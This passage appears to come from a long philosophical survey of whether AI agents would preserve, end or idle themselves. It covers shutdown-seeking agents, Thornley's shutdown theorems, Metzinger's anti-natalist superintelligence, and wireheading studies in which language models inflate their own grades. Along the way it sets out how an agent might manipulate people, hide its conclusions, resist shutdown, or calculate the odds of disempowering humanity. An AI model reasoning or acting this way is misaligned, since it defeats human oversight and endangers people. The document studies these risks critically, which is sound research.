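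By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows approaches 0 over time, however high the true chance is. Each update is reasonable, since survival is evidence of safety. But only the agent's own death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Someone watching a thousand such agents from outside would see about a hundred die at the first step, and so would not underestimate the risk in this way.

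This false confidence is limited to risks that the agent takes. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay put, which is perfectly safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain to kill it. The agent always stays put, so it never gets evidence about the cliff and may keep believing that a jump would be fatal. AIXI comes to believe that it will live forever, but it may still believe that some actions would kill it.

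An agent that wanted to live might therefore die by accident as it became less careful about dangers it had survived. Conversely, an agent that wanted to die but had only unreliable methods would become more confident, after each failure, that those methods did not work.

These results about AIXI's beliefs assume that the missing probability stands for death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that interpreting it as ignorance is just as natural. A program that stops making predictions might describe a world in which the agent dies, or it might be a hypothesis that stops being useful after a certain point. They know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also show that an agent can treat the missing probability as ignorance and still arrive at AIXI's usual formula for value, so one can't tell from the formula which interpretation is right.

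Their objection is a good one against conclusions about AIXI, but it has little force against Theorems 7 and 8, because AIμ knows its environment and any missing probability there is by definition a real chance that the percepts will stop. An AIXI with negative rewards is harder to interpret. It would seek situations in which many of its hypotheses stop making predictions, and these need not be fatal. Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to goals other than reward. If the missing probability does mean death, a designer who gives AIXI such a goal has to assign a utility to every history that stops early, and so must state the value of the agent's end explicitly.

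### Agents designed to seek shutdown

Martin and colleagues suggested that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, and might therefore do so before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. Other proposals of this kind depend on an explicit condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever enough agent might find a way around it. Martin and colleagues called their idea tentative and warned that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

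*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) turned the idea into a detailed proposal for agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would normally switch itself off immediately, so its owners would put obstacles in its way and remove them once it had done some useful work. For instance, they could keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer the agent access in exchange for completed tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it would use the skill to open the safe and shut itself down, and would have no need to use it against people.

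Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits, one of which is that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. Nobody knows how to express human flourishing as a reward, but a designer could define shutdown as a fall in the agent's use of computing power below some threshold, and could reward the agent in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. They accept that the agent might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and then disable the button so that it could keep pressing it without shutting down. One remedy they mention is the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied.

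Another claimed benefit is that a shutdown-seeking agent would have less reason to accumulate resources. An agent with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded. Even at 99.999% confidence, it has a reason to make more paperclips and recount them, which could eventually bring it into conflict with people over resources. A shutdown-seeking agent can't do anything more once it succeeds, and it can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, since anything that is still thinking can be sure that it still exists.

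Goldstein and Robinson suggest that the goal's most important benefit may be that it works as a tripwire. If people arrange the obstacles so that only a dangerous ability would overcome them, an agent that develops this ability will shut down, revealing that it had the ability. This works only if the agent has the shutdown goal. They acknowledge that the proposal does little about an agent that learned some other goal and hides it during testing, or one whose goals later change.

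### Manipulation and threats

Nate Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents in 2015 because such an agent would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. It could do this by being annoying or frightening. The agent would be unsafe if it did harm to get shut down, and useless if it was so irritating that people kept switching it off.

In a draft posted online, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because it would only lead to the agent being shut down. In the published version, they concede that an agent might behave in the most annoying or dangerous ways it could find, and they treat this as a problem of designing the obstacles well. Suppose an agent whose job is to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. They turn it off and build the next version so that disturbing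 pictures serve its goal less well than cute ones. For example, they might respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent just enough computing power to stay on but too little to manipulate anyone or speed up its end. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be hard to prove that no suitable obstacles exist, though they are open to the possibility that none exist for superintelligent agents.

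The reply is reasonable for an agent whose bad behaviour consists of unpleasant pictures, because people can learn from a failure they can survive and correct. But a superintelligence might make a threat that nobody could safely ignore, and people might be unable to recover from its first attempt.

A commenter on the draft raised the related problem that an agent seeking permanent shutdown has a reason to disempower humanity first, because people might otherwise turn it back on. Suppose the agent values permanent shutdown at 1 and everything else at 0. If it shuts down now, there is a 5% chance that someone will restart it, so this option is worth 0.95. If it first tries to take control from people, success is worth 1 because nobody can restart it, and failure is worth 0 because people keep it running. The attempt is therefore worth making only if its chance of success is above 95%.

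Goldstein and Robinson give a similar answer to the worry that a shutdown-seeking agent might attack people before it tries to shut down. They argue that simply trying to shut down is more reliable, because people may respond to an attack by blocking the agent's goal. This argument works for an agent of modest ability, but a superintelligence might well have a better than 95% chance of succeeding. They add in a note that people who noticed an attack could just let the agent shut down at once. In the example, that would make an attack more attractive, because failure would now be worth 0.95, the same as not attacking. The agent would lose nothing by trying, however small its chance of success.

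Goldstein and Robinson also mention that an agent that regards every copy of itself, or every similar system, as part of itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none was left running. A shutdown-seeking agent might also build helpers that do not want to shut down, if that was the quickest way to finish its tasks. They reply that the agent would find it as hard as human designers do to make its helpers safe, and would probably give them the shutdown goal too. Their reply resembles Salib's argument about self-improvement, and both are weakest for a superintelligence.

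In the example with ten steps, subtracting exactly 0.3 from every reward makes the agent neutral about shutdown, because carrying on and ending are both worth 0, but only while its prospects stay the same. If it finds a way to earn 0.4 per step on the old scale, it prefers to carry on, and if its prospects fall to 0.2, it prefers to end. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that this difficulty is much more general. The theorem described earlier covers agents that have a preference about their shutdown button, and a second theorem implies that a useful agent will often have one. Consider an agent that might discover anything from 0 to 5 facts before an early shutdown, or from 0 to 5 before a late one, and that prefers more facts to fewer in each case. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one, and under standard assumptions the agent can be indifferent between the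 two outcomes in at most 6 of them. A third theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. On plausible assumptions, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. One of the standard assumptions is that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley is investigating whether designers could keep agents neutral by training them to violate this assumption.

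### From ideal agents to trained systems

AIμ plans perfectly and knows its environment completely, but it avoids death if its rewards are positive and seeks death if they are negative. Great intelligence therefore does not make an agent want to survive unless its goal makes survival worth something, which fits the orthogonality thesis. Even complete knowledge of a superintelligence's abilities is not enough to predict whether it would shut itself down.

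It is much harder to draw conclusions about trained systems. Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ones in their theorems. AIμ and AIXI also maximise reward by definition, whereas a trained system may pursue a different goal, like Salib's machine that learned to value bending metal. Subtracting a constant from a reward that the system doesn't pursue would not make it seek its own end. A system that did pursue the reward signal might raise the signal directly, which is called wireheading, instead of dying or continuing to earn reward in the ordinary way. Wyeth and Hutter also note that developers make the most capable current systems mainly by training them to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning, which uses reward, still has an important role.

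The scale of rewards can matter during training in a more limited way. If every step of a task carries a penalty and the system can finish early, training will favour versions that do, just as a large penalty per step makes the grid-world robot head for the nearest exit. But a system trained like this has learned to end a task, and may have no view about its own existence. In training, another task usually starts when one ends.

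Another commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft doubted that training with a shutdown button would produce a general wish to be shut down. The commenter argued that a general-purpose model rewarded for pressing a button in one simple world would learn to press it in that world. It would quickly recognise that its other tasks were different and would have no reason to look for a button there. This seems right about what the training would reward, but experiments would have to test whether a given model generalises more widely, including experiments that put language models in situations where they face shutdown.

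The same commenter asked what shutdown would mean for a program that runs a language model many times. Each run ends on its own after producing a small piece of text, other copies of the model may be running elsewhere, and someone may have adjusted or combined some of them. In a joint reply, Goldstein and Robinson suggested that for some agents built on language models, shutdown could mean that the agent stops adding new information to its memory. They also pointed out that people can give such agents a goal in plain English instead of training it into them with rewards. That avoids the problem of choosing a scale for the rewards, but the agent will seek shutdown only if it understands the instruction as intended and adopts it as a goal.

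## Whether a moral argument could lead an agent to prefer non-existence

A moral argument might also convince an agent that existence is bad and lead it to seek its own end, even if nobody gave it that goal or chose a reward scale that favoured it. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagined a superintelligence that comes to think this about conscious life on Earth. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence, or at least being born human, is bad, and anti-natalists usually conclude that people should not have children.

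### Metzinger's scenario

In Metzinger's scenario, the superintelligence is better than people at everything, including moral reasoning, and people accept it as an authority on ethics. It is benevolent and fully respects their interests and the values they originally gave it. The trouble comes from what it learns when it studies conscious life, not from its makers getting its goals wrong.

The agent finds that sentient beings suffer much more often than they could discover for themselves, and that they almost never achieve even a neutral balance over their lives. In *Suffering*, Metzinger (2016) described small pilot studies that bear on this claim. Philosophy students in Mainz carried phones that vibrated at random ten times a day for a week. Each time, they decided whether they would relive the moment just before the vibration forever in an afterlife. On average they chose 11.8 moments,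 or almost 31% of the sample, which implies that they rated only about 38 of the 70 signals. When a second study asked only whether they would like to relive the moment in this life, the figure was a little over 28%.

Metzinger says that these data are not significant and that philosophy students are not a representative sample. People may also not want to relive a moment even if they didn't suffer during it. Few would choose to repeat an hour of washing up, even if they didn't mind it. Metzinger replies that moments people report as neutral often involve a mild frustration that they have learned to put up with. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because reports of neutral moments then no longer count against it.

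The machine also concludes that suffering matters more than happiness. Metzinger's reason is that suffering includes an urgent wish for change, while happy people usually have no strong wish to be happier. Most people also think helping someone who is suffering is more urgent than making a happy person happier. The machine infers from this that people already value reducing suffering above increasing happiness, although they are unaware of it.

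Suppose a life contains 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering. If both count equally, its balance is +40. If suffering counts double, the balance is 100 − 120 = −20. If both count equally but the person has failed to notice another 50 units of suffering, the balance is 100 − 110 = −10. Metzinger leaves open whether the machine would give suffering absolute priority. If it did, a single unit of suffering would outweigh any amount of happiness.

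Finally, the machine knows that no one can suffer from not existing, and it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. This step needs more support, because a being that never exists can't enjoy anything either. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) summarises a supporting argument from the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is merely not bad. Anyone who thinks missing pleasures count against non-existence can accept the rest of the scenario and still reject the machine's conclusion for lives that are good on balance.

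Metzinger says the scenario is a thought experiment, not a prediction, and claims only that one can describe it without contradiction. He grants that the claim about how much sentient beings suffer might be false, or that people might make it false for themselves with meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology.

### Existence bias

Metzinger predicts that people would reject the machine's conclusion however good its arguments were, because of what he calls existence bias. Humans have evolved a tendency to do almost anything to prolong their existence, and when they are uncertain they choose survival by default, even when this is irrational. He distinguishes this bias, which concerns the continuation of life itself, from status-quo bias, a general preference for things as they are.

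The tendency to want to live is surely real, but its evolutionary origin doesn't show that it is mistaken. Evolution also gave people a fear of cliffs, which is justified. Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, thinks the concept has substantial merit but objects that a perspective limited to suffering and happiness leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning. A novelist who would accept ten miserable years to finish a book may understand her own interests well.

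Metzinger adds that a perfectly rational superintelligence would find it easy to end itself, because no bias toward survival would hold it back if it had good grounds for self-destruction or lacked positive reasons to continue. He is right that a machine need not share a bias that evolution gave to animals. But the chess robot had no such bias and still resisted the operator, because an agent with an unfinished goal usually has a positive reason to continue. An agent with no reason to continue does not necessarily have a reason to stop, since both options may be worth the same to it.

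### Ending itself, persuading others and killing others

Someone who accepts the machine's reasoning might think that the machine should destroy itself, persuade others not to procreate, or kill others. An argument for one of these conclusions may give little support to the others.

Metzinger's scenario is mainly about persuasion. He says that anti-natalists would not generally support killing anyone and think humanity should end its existence peacefully. But in *Suffering* he lists the painless and unexpected killing of all sentient beings as the first of six logically possible ways to minimise suffering. He worries about a "benevolent anti-natalist robot" that gives this aim the highest priority and silently prepares to exterminate everyone for purely ethical reasons.

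A machine that wanted only to minimise suffering would have a strong reason to prefer killing. Even if it persuaded everyone to stop having children, the last generation would go on suffering for perhaps a century, and some people might change their minds. The superintelligence in the 2017 essay also respects the interests of people who already exist, which would restrain it. Philosophers disagree about how far anti-natalist reasoning extends. Belshaw (2024), in *A Response to McMahan*, holds that the bad parts of a life are reasons against starting it but the good parts are not reasons for starting it, and concludes that lives already under way should end too. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, criticised this argument, and Belshaw reports that McMahan finds the asymmetry much too radical.

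Metzinger expects humans would immediately declare war on an anti-natalist superintelligence. In a German newspaper version of the essay, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), he points out that the machine would know this risk in advance. Even a machine that intended only to persuade people would then have a reason to hide its conclusion until it was safe from them.

The argument gives the least support to the machine destroying itself. An agent that wants to prevent suffering has a reason to survive for as long as suffering can still arise. If it destroyed itself as soon as it accepted the argument, it would abandon the beings it wanted to help. Metzinger himself notes that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became a "vegan Buddha".

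Suppose that existing causes the agent 5 units of suffering a year and that its work prevents 1,000. It does better to continue. Now suppose its work is finished, but there is a 1% chance each year that new sentient life will appear and, without the agent, suffer 1,000 units. Staying on guard prevents an expected 10 units a year, which is more than 5. The agent prefers to end only when the chance falls below 0.5%. If existing causes it no suffering, it will stay on guard for any chance above zero and be indifferent at exactly zero. Finishing its work therefore removes the agent's reason to continue, but it has a reason to end itself only if its own experience is bad or, as with the reserve manager, its existence endangers its goal.

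A superintelligence might not have bad experiences. Metzinger proposes four necessary conditions for suffering, though he does not claim they are jointly sufficient. A system must be conscious, it must have a conscious model of itself, that model must include states the system wants to end, and the system must be unable to experience the model as a mere model, so it can't distance itself from those states. He thinks a superintelligence might represent its frustrated preferences without conscious suffering, and might already have solved the problem of suffering for itself.

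An agent that does suffer therefore has a milder remedy than self-destruction. If it could alter itself so that one of the four conditions no longer held, its suffering would stop and it could carry on with its work. It might even remove its consciousness and keep operating. Self-destruction would be the better choice only if such changes were impossible or would ruin its ability to prevent suffering in others.

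In the German version, Metzinger also suggests that his scenario could solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no evidence of other civilisations if the universe probably contains many advanced ones. Perhaps those civilisations built compassionate machines and came to a peaceful end. But the machines would have had a reason to remain in case suffering arose again, so we would still have to explain why we see no evidence of the machines.

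### What the makers meant by ethics

Gloor's main objection is that the scenario doesn't specify the choices that determine its result. Before a machine can be told to work out ethics, its makers must decide what they mean by the word, and people may mean different things or nothing very definite. The machine could learn from examples instead, but then the outcome depends on who chooses and labels them. It also depends on which preferences the machine looks for. Gloor argues that if it infers what people want from what they do, it will never conclude that they are biased in favour of existence, because it treats their choices as correct by definition. If it works out what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it could resolve the conflicts within a single person in many ways, which can lead to different answers.

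The objection is convincing, and Metzinger's own view of ethics strengthens it. He denies that there are moral facts for the machine to discover and says that it only looks for the best way to make people's existing intuitions consistent. If he is right, even very intelligent machines could reach different answers. Predicting whether a superintelligence would become an anti-natalist would require knowing how its makers had told it to resolve conflicts between those intuitions.

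For Gloor, the thought experiment raises the question of whether people would let a machine reach this conclusion at all. They could rule it out beforehand by refusing ever to regard the wish to go on existing as a bias, but then the machine could never correct them if they were wrong. If they allowed it, they might get an ethics unrelated to their current goals, imposed through choices that a few developers had made for everyone. *Absolutist AI* (2023) objects on similar grounds to machines that would replace humans with beings that turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently. It argues that a small number of engineers have no right to create technology directed at destroying other people's lives, and that societies do not let even elected officials maximise expected value without constraints.

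Metzinger describes an alternative, Scenario 2, in which the machine helps people change how their brains work, so that their lives contain more good than bad or they no longer suffer from the craving to exist. Gloor prefers this outcome because many more people could support it, whereas universal anti-natalism very probably could not win broad support. He would tolerate a little remaining suffering, such as a rock climber's moments of fear, and wants safeguards so that a failed attempt at utopia does not leave things much worse than before.

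Whether the machine would also prefer Scenario 2 depends on whether it values happiness at all. Suppose that an improved life contains 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. A machine that counts only suffering values this life at −1 and still prefers non-existence, which it values at 0. If a machine gives a unit of happiness just 2% of the weight of a unit of suffering, the life is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and improving lives is better than preventing them. The case for non-existence is therefore strongest if the machine gives happiness almost no weight or can't improve lives much, though the second would be an odd limitation for a superintelligence. Wild animals are a harder case, because Metzinger doubts that even a superintelligence could free them from suffering.

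### Whether moral insight could move an agent

Metzinger's machine acts on its conclusion because he stipulates that it is altruistic. The chess robot is a harder test, because it might find no fault in the same arguments and still keep playing chess.

Followers of David Hume hold that a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes as probably still the dominant one. They think beliefs only represent the world, and that it takes a desire to move an agent to change it. Learning that suffering is bad would therefore lead an agent to act only if it already wanted something that this knowledge bears on. Anti-Humeans hold that a moral belief can motivate by itself or by producing a new desire. If they are right, an agent that came to believe it ought not to exist would have some motivation to end its existence.

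Philosophers also disagree about whether the link between moral judgment and motivation is necessary. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists think that the motivation usually comes from something else, such as a desire to be moral, and may be absent. They point to amoralists, people who seem to make moral judgments but aren't motivated by them. Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and depressives as the usual examples. Many internalists reply that an apparent amoralist either doesn't fully understand moral concepts or isn't making a sincere judgment.

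This reply does little to help predict what a machine will do. An internalist could say that the chess robot only knows what people mean when they call its existence wrong and has not sincerely judged it to be wrong, in which case it would still play chess. Even if it did sincerely make that judgment, its desire to win games might prevail, since contemporary internalists accept that a stronger desire can outweigh moral motivation. Internalism is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, at least if an intelligent agent can lack sincere moral judgments or have goals that outweigh them. A view on which any sufficiently rational agent must be moral would conflict with the thesis directly.

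A moral argument could have much more effect on a machine whose final goal was to do whatever is right. Michael Smith, an internalist, thinks that a person who cared directly only about this would have a fetish, because good people care directly about things like justice and the welfare of those they love. Even if he is wrong about people, the distinction matters for machines. The reserve manager wants species to survive, so a moral argument will change what it does only if the argument bears on their survival. But a machine that wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, might destroy itself, improve lives or do something nobody has thought of, depending on which argument convinces it. Its makers could not predict what it would do, even though they would know its final goal exactly.

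Some writers expect moral insight to make a superintelligence safer. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) mentions a Kantian view that rationality and morality are closely connected, which could lead people to expect a machine with superhuman morality to be benevolent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that this confidence requires several premises, including that reason can discover true moral claims and that humans would benefit if AIs applied them.

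The second of these could fail even if the first were true. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a case from Bostrom in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence acting on it would turn as much matter as possible into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so everyone would die. The result for humans would be as bad as in the worst version of Metzinger's scenario, but this machine would want as much pleasant conscious experience as possible. Moral insight could thus lead a machine to empty the universe of conscious experience or fill it, depending on which moral theory it accepted.

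### How different views would judge an extinction

Torres compares how people with different moral views would judge a human extinction caused by a superintelligence. Torres distinguishes going extinct, a process, from being extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because humanity loses everything it would otherwise have had, such as future happiness, art and science. Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most oppose killing people to bring it about.

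The views differ most sharply if the superintelligence persuades everyone not to have children, using good arguments and no coercion. Someone with an equivalence view would presumably have no objection, while most pro-extinctionists would be pleased. Those who hold further-loss views would still see a colossal tragedy. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years, and some people with further-loss views would weigh the loss of those lives against whatever suffering the machine prevented.

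The condition that nobody is coerced may be hard to meet. In Torres's example the machine uses a superhuman power of social manipulation, and people might be unable to tell whether its argument was good or merely persuasive. The last generation might also suffer badly from loneliness and despair. Benatar thinks this suffering could justify having some children, so that humanity dies out in phases. A machine trying to minimise suffering would also have to take it into account.

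If the superintelligence killed everyone violently, nearly everyone with these views would agree that the killing was terrible, though pro-extinctionists would add that things improved once the last person had died. People with equivalence views disagree about a painless, instantaneous killing, because only some of them think death harms a person who never experiences it coming. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, stresses that a violent extinction would be unimaginably bad even without counting any loss to future generations.

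Some of the disagreement comes from the word "humanity", which Bostrom has defined as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Under that definition, a superintelligence could kill every member of our species without making humanity extinct, as long as it survived. Humanity would become extinct if the superintelligence then destroyed itself and no other intelligent life from Earth remained.

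## Whether an agent might stop acting instead of destroying itself

An agent with no reason to destroy itself might still stop acting if it could fully satisfy its goal without doing anything in the world. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) argued that every human-designed superintelligence will eventually do this.

### The unsolved puzzle

Menezes's example is a sliding-block puzzle, with eight numbered tiles and one empty space in a 3 × 3 grid. The agent has to slide the tiles into order, and its utility after n moves is

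u = 100 − n if the tiles are in order
u = −n if they are not

From Menezes's starting position, the shortest solution takes two moves, so the best score is 98. He then supposes that the agent can rewrite its utility function. If it switches to a function that gives every arrangement of the tiles an infinite score, it gets the highest possible score without solving the puzzle. It then has no reason to make another move and becomes inert.

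Menezes thinks that designers can't prevent this. A superintelligence could, by definition, get around any protection a human could devise, perhaps by persuading someone to make the change for it. He concludes, paradoxically, that better protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous. An agent that can't break its protection keeps pursuing its original goal, with whatever side effects that has, while one that can will eventually do nothing.

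The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted a similar idea, that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek. Bach called the idea the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, though it is not a mathematical theorem. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for it with the example of a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of smiles. Such a machine might be able to turn the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but falsifying its camera input or adding to its smile counter directly would be faster and less risky.

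A commenter on the post asked whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't prefer tasks just because they are easy. Effort matters to it only if effort lowers its utility, as each move does in the puzzle. The easier option also has to count as success by the agent's own evaluation.

### Judging a change by the present goal

The main objection to Menezes is that the agent has to use its current utility function to decide whether to rewrite that function. Under the current function, a puzzle with its tiles out of order is never worth more than 0. If rewriting takes no moves, rewriting and then stopping is worth 0, while solving the puzzle is worth 98. Menezes gets the opposite answer by comparing 98 under the old function with infinity under the new one. An agent that uses only the old function will not rewrite it, however easily it could break the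 function's protection.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out exactly when the objection holds. They modelled agents that can change themselves in any way at any time, and compared three ways such an agent might value its future.

A hedonistic agent values each future by the utility function it will have at that point. Everitt and colleagues proved that the best policy for this agent is to adopt a function that gives every situation the top score. An ignorant agent judges futures by its present function but predicts its future actions as if self-modification would not affect them. It is therefore indifferent to changing itself, and may do so by accident and perform badly afterwards. A realistic agent also judges futures by its present function, but it correctly predicts that a changed self would act differently,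 so it makes only changes that leave its actions just as good by its original function.

In the puzzle, the hedonistic agent assigns infinite value to rewriting and does it. The ignorant agent assigns a value of 98 to both rewriting and not rewriting, because it expects to solve the puzzle either way. The realistic agent assigns a value of 0 to rewriting and refuses.

Menezes is therefore right about hedonistic agents, but he needs a further argument to show that every designed superintelligence would be one. People might well build a hedonistic agent by mistake. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to produce a hedonistic or an ignorant agent. A realistic agent has a drawback too, because it will resist correction if its designers got its utility function wrong.

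Southan and colleagues' argument that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals doesn't undermine this result, because a realistic agent is defined as one that values the future by its present goal. The assumption of perfect rationality is a more serious limitation. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that the result fails for agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misunderstand their environment or discount the future incorrectly. Self-modification can make their performance deteriorate exponentially. A superintelligence would presumably have smaller flaws, but any real agent would have some, so its goals might drift. There is no particular reason, though, to expect them to drift towards inaction.

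### Wireheading

Everitt and colleagues also point out that their result does not cover the case where a chess agent leaves its utility function alone but alters the chessboard program to receive a high reward without winning. This would be wireheading, because the agent would raise its reward signal directly. The name goes back to experiments published in 1954. Africa and Ting (2025) recount in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

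If an agent's final goal is a high reward signal, the objection to Menezes gives no protection against wireheading, because a higher signal is what the agent wants already. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. A reward-maximising agent can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The agent may not be sure that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau argue that it will start using the box at the latest when

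P > 1 / (2 − r)

where P is the probability it gives to the box being real and r is the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box. If r is 0.5, the agent needs to be at most 67% sure. If r is 0.9, the figure is 91%, since it has less to gain.

An agent whose utility depends on the outside world is different. Suppose the reserve manager counts species with cameras. It could hold pictures of rare birds in front of the lenses, which would work if its goal were a high count. But if it wants the species to survive, it knows that the pictures don't help them, and it would object to anyone who put them there.

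Designers need to do more than describe the goal in terms of the world. Ring and Orseau's "goal-seeking" agent also uses the delusion box, because its utility depends only on what it observes, so false observations can satisfy it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of its environment. That works only if the model is accurate, but an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems. The paper gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

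Defenders of the Lebowski theorem ask why a machine would pursue the real goal if its makers rewarded it only for a proxy. They add that if a machine understood winning at chess well enough to reject every way of cheating, it could also understand what people mean by "harmless", and alignment would be easy. The usual reply is that a single failure to specify the safeguards could be catastrophic. But the defenders also overlook that, if the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine can understand a goal without having it. Knowing that people trained a machine with rewards is not enough to tell whether its goal is the reward signal or something that accompanied it during training.

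Two experiments show how training can lead to wireheading in simple systems. Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama's average reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 with an external grader. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they set it. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a system can wirehead without abandoning its task.

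In the other experiment, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents earned rewards for success and for relieving simulated needs, such as a need to explore. When they could not tamper with their needs, 71 of 80 agents learned the task. When Metoyer added an action that reset those needs, only 2 of 80 did, and the agents' choices remained close to random.

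An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in an episode, and on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, it could have earned more by solving the task. Under the best policy, the agent would have pressed the reset button once or twice and then reached the goal. A small penalty for each press was enough to restore learning. The failure therefore came from the learning process, and a superintelligence would presumably find the better policy. So if easy reward is limited, even an ideal reward maximiser may have to keep doing its job.

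### What a wireheading agent would do next

Once Menezes's agent has a score of infinity that nothing can lower, every action is equally good, so it has no reason to protect itself or to stay still. Calling it inert assumes that an agent with no preference among actions does nothing.

A reward maximiser, by contrast, gains more reward at every step it exists. Suppose it has fixed its reward signal at 1, and at each step there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off. It will last 10 steps on average and collect 10. If it can cut the chance to 1%, it will collect 100 on average. It can keep the signal at 1 while it builds its defences, so it can do this work without losing reward. Ring and Orseau note that, unlike a human drug user, such an agent can still reason and receive information from the world.

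Ring and Orseau considered a mortal agent whose program is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. With a delusion box, the intact agent gets the maximum reward at every step, so it does best by staying intact for as long as possible. They conclude that it should then behave in the same way as an agent whose only goal is survival. They present this as a special case, but the reasoning should apply widely, since any reward maximiser that has secured a high signal can lose it by being destroyed.

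How much such an agent would do depends on the dangers it faces. It could hide, negotiate or eliminate threats. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, suggest that it might run many copies of itself at high speed and transform the Earth to keep them running. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* argues that if the agent became powerful enough, it would use all the available energy to fortify the camera through which it receives its reward, leaving none for people. The argument assumes that even a small gain in security is always worth pursuing, which is true of a strict maximiser with nothing else to spend energy on.

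A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* thinks that people would take only a few days to turn off a machine that had obviously hacked its reward. But the machine could build a second, very active AI to protect its reward signal, and then sit inert at maximum reward until the sun burned out.

Any of these agents would do worse by destroying itself, because death counts as a reward of 0 and they are getting more than that. If rewards run from −1 to 0, however, the best possible signal is also worth 0. An agent given negative rewards to make it destroy itself might instead set its signal to 0 and keep running, since both options would be worth the same to it. If it thought someone might later restore the negative rewards, death would be the safer choice.

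Some agents would have a reason to make themselves inert. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, introduced the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent an extremely high reward for making itself unable to act again. A utility maximiser would accept if the reward was larger than anything else it could get. *Simpleton Gambit* notes that an agent that accepted by mistake would end up with very little, because it could no longer act to correct the mistake. An agent that cares about the outside world could also run out of things to do. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* suggests that a paperclip maximiser might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop. An agent might also stop because its goal lost its meaning as its understanding grew.

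### Designed and evolved agents

Menezes also claims that people should expect an agent to want to go on existing only if it is part of an evolutionary process. Evolution eliminates lineages that fail to persist, whereas a designer can give a machine any utility function. He infers that people who fear a self-preserving superintelligence are mistakenly attributing a human drive to machines.

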